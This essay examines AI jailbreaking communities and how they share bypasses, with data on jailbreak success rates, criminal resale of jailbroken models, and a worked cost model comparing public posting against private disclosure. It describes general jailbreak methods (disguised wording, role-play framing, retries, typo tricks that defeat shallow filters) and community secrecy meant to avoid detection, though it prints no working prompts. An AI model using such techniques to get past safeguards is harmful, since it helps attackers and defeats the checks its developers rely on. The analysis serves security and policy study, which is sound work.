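The people on Discord who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview reportedly avoided asking it about hacking. Jailbreakers, by contrast, look for requests that a model should refuse and try to get it to answer them. Most use public models from ordinary accounts, but the bypasses they find matter for unreleased models too, because someone with a stolen login still has to get past the model's safeguards.

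### How members work together

The closest look at how jailbreakers work comes from Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each of them whom else to talk to. They also asked people to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person. The researchers built their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. This is a good way to learn what jailbreakers do and why, but it can't show how common any of it is, so they mostly avoided giving numbers.

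At that time, the group had no more than a dozen active people on Twitter, by one participant's estimate, and they borrowed and varied one another's ideas. People also met on Reddit, Discord and Slack, where professional red teamers had an invitation-only group. The hobby grew quickly, and a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in its first six months.

Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and stopped when the answer looked good enough. Inie and colleagues sorted their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Broadly, people disguised the wording of a request, argued with the model as they might with a person, put the request inside a story or an imaginary world, or kept trying, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

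Little of this takes training. In *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak models, and some with no computing expertise succeeded. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to succeed more often.

Members gained status by being quick, original or funny. One participant's post, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, reached about 100,000 people. Members were also careful about credit. Someone who collected examples for a blog post insisted that most were other people's work. Only one participant remembered anyone objecting to what they had published, and it happened once.

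JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, ranked jailbreak prompts by user votes. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people submitted prompts, the site checked them briefly, and users voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that had stopped working could drop in the ranking. The ranking was as useful to companies deciding what to block first as it was to beginners looking for a working jailbreak.

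### What people shared in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this sharing on a much larger scale. It combined two existing datasets with prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag, but three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost completely. They found the Discord servers through a public directory, so the study leaves out hidden groups.

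Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once. Only 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The busiest account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Many of the prompts were variants of one another, and the researchers grouped them into 131 families by similar wording. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. These small families circulated for an average of 42 days and involved two accounts. The 11 largest lasted about 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The researchers suspect the large families lasted because they worked, which gave people a reason to copy and adapt them.

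Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families by combining them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. The results for three versions of GPT-3.5 show that the prompts stopped working suddenly.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
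|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered so many questions without a jailbreak because it rarely refused the ones about political campaigning or legal and financial advice. Jailbreaks made far more difference to questions about malware. The March version answered 8.7% of those without a jailbreak and 64% with an average jailbreak.

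By November, adding a typical jailbreak made the model much less likely to answer. It even refused to add 1 and 1 if the request included one of the old prompts. OpenAI had apparently trained the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognize the prompts themselves. This defense was shallow, since the success rate of the best jailbreak rose from 48% to 86% when the researchers introduced typos into 10% of the words.

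### From a private server to the public

Most of the large families first appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" began on Discord in early April 2023 but didn't reach the websites until 109 days later, in July, or Reddit until 142 days later, in August. In comments on Discord, members asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, which explains the delay.

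The last prompt from this family in the collection dates from September 9, less than three weeks after the family reached Reddit. This fits the members' fear that publicity would ruin their jailbreak, although they may have lost interest instead.

For those 109 days, the secrecy slowed both early warning and proliferation, because neither OpenAI nor anyone who wanted to misuse the prompts had a public post to learn from. Members of the same hobby can be both open and secretive, since they show off bypasses that are about to stop working and protect those they still want to use.

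From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the new jailbreaks. On some of these sites, users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so visitors could chat with the result without seeing the prompt. This audience is much wider than a Discord server's and includes people who would never have tried to write a jailbreak.

Other bypasses become public immediately. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 p.m., a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter, or Pliny the Liberator, posted a prompt on X that got the model to write explicit song lyrics and try to diagnose illnesses from X-ray images, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). Anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it.

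The prompt included a line of symbols, known as the Pliny divider, that serves as a kind of signature. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the web page for a podcast interview with Pliny, reports that the divider now appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages because AI models have learned it. Presumably the models' training data included many copies of Pliny's posts, which suggests that the text spread widely. However, a model that prints the divider has not necessarily dropped its safeguards.

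### Newer measurements and stronger safeguards

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Attacks that resembled psychological manipulation worked much better than technical tricks, and those that worked on one model often failed on another. In 2023, by contrast, the best community prompts, mostly written for ChatGPT, succeeded at least 91% of the time on each of the other models Shen and colleagues tested. Someone with access to an unreleased model can therefore no longer count on a prompt written for a different model, although models from the same company may still share weaknesses.

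*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines whether amateurs' attacks were becoming more sophisticated. The researchers gathered 2.2 million chatbot conversations, some from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacking conference, and compared about 104,000 of them on 12 measures, such as length, vocabulary range and predictability. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary conversations, even among dedicated jailbreakers, and did not become more complex over time. The chatbots' answers became less toxic over the same period. The researchers conclude that users' attacks are stuck at a certain level of sophistication while defenses keep improving.

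The evidence of safer answers is less reassuring because of how the researchers defined a jailbreak. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers as toxic. An exchange of insults could therefore count, while a polite request for working malware might not. The evidence also comes from one collection of conversations and mostly reflects a single drop in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to an update of OpenAI's models. It is weak evidence about the much stronger safeguards of 2026.

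Early jailbreakers mostly had to fool one model. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed could not think of a time when the attacks had failed. Companies have since added classifiers, some of which monitor the model's internal activity, so an attack may have to get past several systems at once, as CNAS explains. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defenses over 1,700 hours and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one.

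In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a method that gradually improves an attack using only the model's responses. It doesn't require the weights, so it works on hosted models. According to CNAS, this made jailbreaks easier to find again.

This probably helps organized teams more than the average hobbyist. Someone who spends an afternoon inventing stories for a chatbot has a much harder task than in 2023. A team with software that sends thousands of slightly different requests has a better chance of finding a bypass, if the company doesn't close its accounts first.

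### What companies and criminals take from the communities

AI companies respond to what people post. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed saw attacks stop working from week to week, and many no longer worked by the time the study came out. The researchers think this is partly because the community was so open. Security firms follow the communities too. Pillar Security's *Top 5 AI jailbreaking communities to follow* lists BASI, the Discord server Pliny founded, first.

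A private report doesn't always get a response. Shen and colleagues disclosed their findings to OpenAI and four other organizations, but only one had acknowledged the findings when they submitted their paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Hobbyists with no contacts at a company may reasonably think a popular post is the quickest way to reach its staff.

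Blocking a prompt may not remove the weakness behind it. Pliny told VentureBeat that no company had ever fully patched one of the jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to revive them. That is a boast, but the experiment with typos supports it. Whether these repairs reduce harm depends on how many people bother to revive a blocked prompt.

Criminals also use jailbreaks, and some sell access to jailbroken models, so their customers don't need to know anything about jailbreaking. Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that advertises to cybercriminals, resells jailbroken access to xAI's Grok, according to research that Todd describes in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. The service publishes prices for five tiers, and anyone can find it through Google. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*,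 reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

These services are good evidence that criminals want jailbreaks, but not that hobbyists supply them. A seller could copy a prompt from a forum, buy one or write one, and the customers would see no difference.

Some criminals advertise AI services that don't need jailbreaking. In September 2026, the security company Sophos found someone on a hacking forum selling subscriptions to Luciferus, an uncensored AI service that can write malware. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes the service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. If jailbreaks of the leading models were easy to get and kept working, fewer people would pay for a substitute.

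A public idea can also be both a warning and a set of instructions. Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting, 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a real case, that attackers could use one jailbroken model to divide a malicious job among several AI agents. A dated prediction like this is the kind of evidence that would support the early-warning claim. But if Anthropic could have learned from it, so could the attackers, and it is unclear whether either did.

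### The argument for posting jailbreaks

Pliny started the Discord server BASI in 2023 with a few friends from Twitter, who challenged one another to extract hidden instructions from customized chatbots. By December 2025, it had 40,000 members. Its entry in Discord's server directory calls it the top server for AI jailbreaking and red teaming. Its stated aims include teaching people about jailbreaks and advancing AI research. Pliny sees the work as a public service that helps companies do their job.

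Pliny mainly argues that safeguards give the public a false sense of security. Latent Space summarizes this view as "security theater," meaning that restrictions make models less useful without making anyone safer, and that real protection has to come from the systems around a model and measures in the physical world. If a company says its model will refuse dangerous requests, and a stranger publishes a way around the refusals four hours after launch, everyone can see the assurance was wrong. If the stranger reported it privately instead, the company could block that one prompt and keep making the same claim.

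Two of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed gave related reasons. One wanted the public to understand that these systems break down as soon as they face a clever opponent. The other was worried about attacks in which text from an untrusted source overrides a developer's instructions. Nobody knew how to fix this flaw, and the interviewee thought developers needed to know about it because there were products they should not build. The second reason is a particularly good argument for openness, since keeping quiet about a flaw gains very little time if there is no fix to wait for.

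The best-known jailbreakers apply the same principle to the companies. BT6, a group of 28 hackers that Pliny helps lead, vets its members for skill and integrity and turns down work if it can't publish the data. Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic jailbreaking challenge after a dispute over faults in the test and access to the results. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* says Pliny hit a bug in the challenge's interface and then called on Anthropic to release the data it had collected. Anthropic therefore lost some help from people skilled at finding the bypasses it was looking for.

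The main objection to posting jailbreaks is that they reach people who could not have found them on their own. This objection was fairly weak in 2023, when untrained people could jailbreak the leading models themselves. It has become stronger as safeguards have improved, because fewer people can now get past them unaided. Creo and colleagues have a similar worry about academic research, warning that ordinary users might copy a sophisticated published attack they would never have invented and do widespread harm before companies adapt.

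CNAS proposes that officials judge how serious a jailbreak is partly by how easily it can spread. Its measure, called diffusion, runs from a jailbreak that only one expert team can reproduce to a prompt that anyone can copy. Publishing a general technique falls in between, because readers still have to work out the details.

Pliny responds that locking down the leading models is futile because open models are close behind. This is true for many requests, where a posted jailbreak adds little. The argument is less convincing for a model like Mythos, which had no downloadable equal at hacking when it came out.

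Someone who finds a jailbreak can also expose a false assurance without giving everyone the means to exploit it. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a universal jailbreak discovered during work on ways to monitor AI models for scheming. The jailbreak was reported where there was a way to do so, and the description published afterward was general and left out the prompt. Withholding the prompt protects the public better, but readers have to trust that the jailbreak works. Even posted examples may not settle whether a jailbreak works. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

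### Hobbyists, paid testers and government testers

Hobbyists generally have to wait for a model's release, but then they try it on almost anything, from song lyrics to drug recipes. They are usually satisfied when the model gives an answer it should have refused. Paid testers tend to be more systematic and look for particular kinds of failure. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described making a grid with attack methods along one side and characteristics such as race, age and disability along the other, to see where a model was most likely to produce something offensive.

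Government testers have concentrated on serious misuse. Within hours, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to long agentic tasks. In July 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also within hours (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

| | Hobbyists | Paid testers | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
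| When they get a model | Usually on release | Often before release | Often before release |
| What they tend to find | Prompts that produce a forbidden answer in a chat | Failures of the kinds the company asked about, including narrow jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks, some of which last through long tasks |
| Who usually hears first | Other members or the public | The company | The company and the government |

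The groups overlap, since Pliny also does paid red teaming and professionals borrow ideas from hobbyists. They work with different models, budgets and amounts of time, so the table doesn't show which group is most skilled. AISI may find deeper jailbreaks partly because it has better access and can spend days on one model.

AISI's results weaken the argument that the public needs hobbyists to learn that safeguards can fail. Hobbyists are more useful for testing models that no government institute tests, and for finding strange failures that a team checking whether a model will help with weapons or hacking would have no reason to look for.

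## When making a flaw public reduces harm

Whether posting a jailbreak publicly does more good than harm depends largely on how soon attackers would have found it anyway and how quickly the company can repair its model. Software security researchers have argued about both questions for more than twenty years, using records of thousands of flaws.

### Rescorla's doubts about finding flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for security flaws does any measurable good. He agreed that it is better for a friendly researcher to find a flaw than for an attacker to. But publishing a flaw, even with a fix, tells every attacker about it, and many users take months to install the fix. Publication therefore causes some break-ins that would not otherwise have happened. It can prevent enough others to make up for these only if attackers would soon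 have found the same flaw, or if removing flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find.

Rescorla compared the costs of publishing and keeping quiet. Call the cost of the break-ins that follow publication C_pub, and the cost of break-ins while only a small group of attackers knows about the flaw C_priv. Let p be the chance that attackers find the flaw if its discoverer says nothing. Publishing costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing if no attacker finds the flaw, and C_priv + C_pub if one does, because the flaw eventually becomes public anyway. Publishing is cheaper only if

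p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose, for illustration, that secret exploitation does a tenth as much damage as public exploitation. Publishing then reduces harm only if p is more than 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%.

The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them a year, the chance that someone finds a particular one within the year is 5%. If it has only 100, the chance is 50%, and half the flaws are gone by the end of the year. When flaws are few enough to run out, people also keep finding the same ones. This assumes, as Rescorla did, that people find flaws in no particular order.

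If undiscovered flaws were running out, people should have reported fewer flaws in a version of a program as it aged. Rescorla looked for this pattern in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and found no significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped flaws by the year the faulty code first appeared, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

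The data did not rule out a slow depletion of flaws, with half found in about 2.5 years (Rescorla says three and a half elsewhere in the paper). Even then, he thought publishing probably wasn't worthwhile. Economists usually count a future loss as 3% to 12% smaller for each year it is delayed. At those rates, a discovery by attackers would have to do between 12% and 52% more damage than one by a friendly researcher to justify publishing now. Rescorla doubted that it would, partly because some observers thought flaws known only to attackers leaked within about a month.

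Rescorla treats attackers as a single group. In a mailing-list exchange that June, he quoted Arnold Reinhold, who distinguished "ego hackers" from petty criminals and from terrorists, organized criminals and hostile governments. Reinhold thought the ego hackers might serve as beta testers for security, and people now say something very similar about AI hobbyists.

### The reply from OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, looked for the same decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if reports did not become rarer there, they probably would not in less careful projects either. ICAT often did not list all the older versions of a program that had a flaw, so the two read the old source code to find when each flaw had first appeared.

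The study covered 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 across fifteen releases. Of these, 87 were already present in the first release studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Based on a model fitted to the data, people had found an estimated 68% or so of the old flaws by the end of the period.

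So careful work can shrink the stock of flaws, at least in one system. The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking. If researchers lost interest in the old code, reports would fall even though the flaws were still there. Ozment and Schechter also had to count some groups of flaws as one because other projects had released the fixes in bundles, which may have exaggerated the decline. But later work supports their finding. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure.

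The two sides disagree less than it seems. In OpenBSD, the decline became statistically significant only after six years. Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, so he could easily have missed a slow decline there. But he had nearly seven years of data on Windows NT and Solaris and still found no reliable decline, so OpenBSD may have been better maintained.

The decline in OpenBSD was also slow. Half the old flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Rescorla had allowed for similarly slow depletion and still thought it too weak to justify publishing. Ozment and Schechter therefore gave good reason to think the stock of flaws can shrink, but they did not show that publishing each flaw reduces harm, which also depends on how often attackers find the same flaws.

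### How often two people find the same flaw

Thor Lancelot Simon, another participant on the mailing list, told Rescorla that in his experience, others were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied this enough. In 2017, two teams published estimates of how often different people find the same flaw, and the estimates differed by a factor of two to four.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, from a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used flaws that the software's makers had not fixed when BUSBY found them. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public. In a typical year, outsiders disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret at the start of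 the year. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from public and internal bug trackers. They found that 340 of these, or 12.7%, had been reported by at least two different parties.

| Study | Software | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|---|
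| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Various, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.76% in a typical year |

These figures are lower than Herr and colleagues' original estimate of 15% to 20% within a year, reported in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). The team then found that many of the duplicates in Chrome's tracker were cases where Google's automatic testing software, or one person, had reported the same flaw twice, and removed them.

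The remaining gap between the studies comes mostly from what they counted. BUSBY's researchers were professionals who wanted flaws that would stay secret and that a customer could use in an attack. Bug trackers cover every serious flaw that anyone reports, including those that are easy to find. The studies also differed in whose discoveries they compared. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public later found flaws that one skilled private group already knew about, while Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two parties found the same flaw, including Google's own testers.

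Both studies miss people who find a flaw and tell nobody. According to Hanno's blog, one group's records can't show how many of its flaws other secretive groups also had. Ablon and Bogart's 5.76% is the rate at which flaws became public, and the rate at which other attackers found them could be much higher. Herr and colleagues could also count duplicates only until the fix came out, because few people report a flaw after that. But some of their duplicates may not have been independent, because when a well-known researcher finds a flaw in one part of a program, others start looking there too.

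Ablon and Bogart also found evidence against Rescorla's assumption that attackers' secrets leak within about a month. They estimated that an exploit like BUSBY's lasts 6.9 years on average before someone discloses the flaw behind it. None of the exploit developers they spoke to thought that a customer's use of an exploit had ever given it away, although developers rarely learn how customers use their exploits. Secret exploitation may therefore go on for years and do more harm than Rescorla supposed, which makes it more worthwhile to report a flaw that attackers are likely to find.

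Amateurs' discoveries probably resemble those in the bug trackers more than BUSBY's. If an untrained person can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, someone else probably can too. Bugcrowd, a company that organizes bug hunting, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the flaws in its most severe category and 28.1% of those in the next category down.

AI may also be making rediscovery more common. According to a Hacker News comment, which is weak evidence, the security firm Trail of Bits has a project that uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws. OpenAI's tool reportedly found, independently, code patterns matching four of six flaws that the developers of the networking program dnsmasq later fixed. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they will often find the same flaws.

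### Whether publicity makes vendors hurry

Publishing a flaw might also reduce harm by embarrassing the vendor into fixing it sooner. Rescorla left embarrassment out of his calculation because he knew of no good data on whether it made vendors produce safer software.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, studied how quickly vendors fixed flaws, using records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a center that passes reports from finders to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster. They fixed flaws that CERT/CC had not handled more slowly, which suggests that it matters who makes a private report. GitGuardian's first alert about the xAI key went to the employee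 who had leaked it, and nothing happened for two months.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, cast doubt on the effect by plotting the team's figures for 2001 to 2003 and contrasting the result with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors hurry. A simple plot may mislead, because published flaws may differ from privately reported ones, for example in severity. But the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 29 days.

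Publicity can also fail to make companies treat a flaw as more urgent. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before a fix was available, criminals got a head start and companies responded with no more urgency. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide what to fix first, but the result is plausible, because publishing a description of a flaw already puts pressure on the software's maker, and adding attack code mainly saves attackers work.

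Arora and colleagues measured the effect of actual disclosure. A finder who reports a flaw privately and threatens to publish it later may put much of the same pressure on the vendor without informing attackers in the meantime. It is harder to say how much of the 29 days a threat alone would save, and this presumably depends on whether the vendor believes the threat.

### Silence, posting and private reports

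A calculation with invented numbers shows how discovery rates and repair times combine. Suppose a flaw would last for L = 2 years if nobody reported it, until the product went out of use. Attackers find it at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the chance that they find it in any one year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. That is toward the high end of the rates in Herr and colleagues' data. Once attackers have found the flaw, they exploit it quietly, causing 1 unit of harm a year.

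If the discoverer says nothing, the expected cost is

L − (1 − e^(−0.2 × L)) ÷ 0.2 = 2 − (1 − e^(−0.4)) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2 − 1.65 = 0.35 units.

The 2 is the number of years attackers would spend exploiting the flaw if they had it from the first day. The 1.65 is the average number of those years in which no attacker has it yet. The difference is the average time attackers spend exploiting it.

Posting the flaw publicly reveals it to everyone at once. Suppose this raises the harm to 10 units a year until the company repairs the flaw. If the repair takes 0.1 year, or about five weeks, the harm totals 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. If it takes 0.02 year, or about a week, the harm totals 0.2 units.

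After a private report, attackers can still find the flaw on their own until the company repairs it. Replacing the two years in the formula for silence with the repair time gives 0.1 − (1 − e^(−0.02)) ÷ 0.2, or about 0.001 units.

| What the discoverer does | Time until repair | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Never repaired | 0.35 |
| Posts it | Five weeks | 1.0 |
| Posts it | One week | 0.2 |
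| Reports it privately | Five weeks | 0.001 |
| Reports it privately, and the company ignores the report | Never repaired | 0.35 |

Posting a flaw publicly is better than silence only if the company repairs it within about 13 days. A private report is far better than either, even if the company is slow. A post that leads to a repair in a week results in 0.2 units of harm, and the company could take almost a year and a half to act on a private report before the harm reached that level. Posting is better than a private report only if the company would leave a privately reported flaw unrepaired for a very long time.

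The 29-day speedup that Arora and colleagues estimated doesn't change this. If a vendor would take 60 days to fix a flaw after a private report and 31 days after a public post, the private report leads to about 0.003 units of harm and the post to about 0.85. Getting the fix a month earlier prevents very little harm if every attacker knows about the flaw while the vendor works on it.

The 13-day limit depends heavily on what attackers know or would soon find out.

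| Assumption about attackers | Cost of silence | Posting beats silence if repair takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| They find the flaw at a rate of 0.2 a year | 0.35 | 13 days |
| They find it at 0.06 a year, close to Ablon and Bogart's figure | 0.12 | 4 days |
| They find it at 2 a year | 1.5 | 55 days |
| They already have it | 2.0 | 73 days |

The table explains some of the disagreement about disclosure. Someone who believes that criminals already have every flaw will see little harm in a public post, while someone who has found a subtle flaw that others might miss for years should be much more reluctant to post it. The 13-day limit also depends on how many people act on the post. It would shrink to about 31 hours if posting caused 100 units of harm a year instead of 10.

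The formula assumes that attackers' chance of finding a flaw stays constant, which is too simple. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, so a private report is somewhat riskier than the formula suggests. But even if attackers have a 14% chance (the one-month figure for Android) of finding the flaw while the company is working on it, and exploit it for half of the five weeks, the expected harm is only about 0.007 units.

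### Hosted models and copied weights

The calculation leaves out the delay between a vendor releasing a fix for ordinary software and users installing it. The harm continues during that delay, which is why Rescorla thought automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive. Hosted AI models have no such delay, because a changed safeguard applies to every user at once.

A company can also close some routes to a hosted model quickly. OpenAI ended access to o1 in about two hours, and Anthropic contained the contractors' access to Mythos within 90 minutes of the tip. At 10 units a year, a public post followed by a two-hour repair does about 0.002 units of harm. The users who posted about o1 on X probably did very little harm because the access ended so soon, though a post about a model with Mythos's hacking abilities could do far more damage per hour than one about an ordinary chatbot.

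Companies can also repair hosted models quietly. Rescorla acknowledged in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without revealing them. This is difficult with ordinary software because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what changed. GLM-5.3 similarly built attacks from Firefox's published fixes before users had received them. Outsiders can't compare two versions of a hosted model and can only notice that a prompt has stopped working. Rescorla's objection to disclosure is therefore weakest when someone privately reports a flaw in a hosted model.

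Nobody can repair weights that strangers have copied. In the calculation, posting a flaw in them causes 10 units of harm a year for the full two years, or 20 in total, compared with 0.35 for staying silent. A private report does no more than silence to reduce harm from the existing copies, but it may help the company make its next model safer.

The 20 units are misleading for most jailbreaks. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a tool like Heretic, so a posted jailbreak gives them little they didn't already have. The calculation fits better if a jailbreak found on copied weights also works on a hosted model. The company can still repair the hosted model, so a discoverer who posts the jailbreak before telling the company exposes that model needlessly.

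### Whether jailbreaks run out

Rescorla also asked whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. For jailbreaks, the most direct evidence comes from 0DIN, a program that pays researchers for jailbreaks and catalogs them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN tests its whole catalog on every new model at release, and that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

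That is a fall of 30% from the first model to the second, and of 88% from the second to the third. Hall calls the eleven a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 shortly after its launch, before 0DIN's researchers could try new techniques on it. 0DIN sells a tool for testing models, so it has more to gain from readers worrying about the eleven that still worked than from reporting such a large fall, which makes the fall more believable.

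The figures are still hard to interpret. Hall does not give the size of the catalog at each test, how 0DIN decided that a jailbreak worked, or how dangerous the answers were. Eleven jailbreaks that produce rude song lyrics would matter less than one that produces working malware. The count also covers only known jailbreaks, so a company could block everything in 0DIN's catalog while people went on finding new ones as fast as ever. Ozment and Schechter tracked how often people found new flaws in the same old code. The equivalent for AI would be the number of new jailbreaks that a steady amount of effort produces each month against one model.

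The answer also depends on whether a jailbreak means a single prompt or the trick behind it. There are practically endless ways to word a request, and two people are unlikely to write exactly the same prompt, so by Rescorla's reasoning, blocking individual prompts would be nearly worthless. But many prompts rely on the same trick, as the families that Shen and colleagues identified suggest. The stock of tricks may be small enough to deplete, and different people are much more likely to come up with the same trick than the same wording.

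Repairs can therefore reduce the stock only if they block the underlying trick and not just the reported prompt. The November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 did this poorly, since adding typos was enough to make the best old prompts work again. The difference between blocking a prompt and blocking a trick may also explain why Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak, while Pliny thinks they never fully do.

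The fall in 0DIN's count is some evidence that newer safeguards generalize better, since Anthropic probably hadn't seen and separately blocked every jailbreak in a private company's catalog. But it doesn't show that reports from hobbyists caused the improvement. Anthropic may have added classifiers that block whole subjects, which would stop many old jailbreaks whether or not anyone had reported them. Skilled testers could also still find new jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found one for Fable 5 within hours.

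The case for posting a jailbreak is much weaker if the company's fix doesn't also block reworded versions. Suppose the company blocks the posted prompt within a week, but people who learned the trick from the post reword it, so that 20% of the harm continues for the rest of the two years. The total harm is then 0.2 + 0.2 × 10 × 1.98, or about 4.2 units, instead of 0.2 with a complete fix. For posting to beat silence, the fix would have to stop more than 99% of the misuse. This estimate is too pessimistic if people lose interest in old jailbreaks, as they often do. Still, a company that blocks a posted prompt the same day has not necessarily fixed the underlying weakness that quickly.

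Rescorla criticized only the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. Most of what hobbyists post is routine, such as another variation on a role-play prompt that the company has seen hundreds of times. The company learns almost nothing from it, while beginners get a jailbreak that works today. A new trick is much more useful to the company, because a single repair might block a whole family of jailbreaks. It would also be more useful to attackers, so it is worth reporting privately first.

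## How jailbreak reports are judged: the Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a hobbyist and a team of professional researchers each claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic rejected the hobbyist's claim within days, and it had little further effect. The professionals' claim reached the US government, which, three days after the model's release, barred all foreign nationals from using it.

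Fable 5 had been open to the public since June 9, and the professionals worked for Amazon, so the case is evidence about how companies and governments receive warnings, not about how hobbyists gain access to unreleased models. It is still relevant to restricted models because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The main difference was Fable 5's much stronger safeguards, so anyone who got past all of them would in effect have had the restricted model.

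### Pliny's claim

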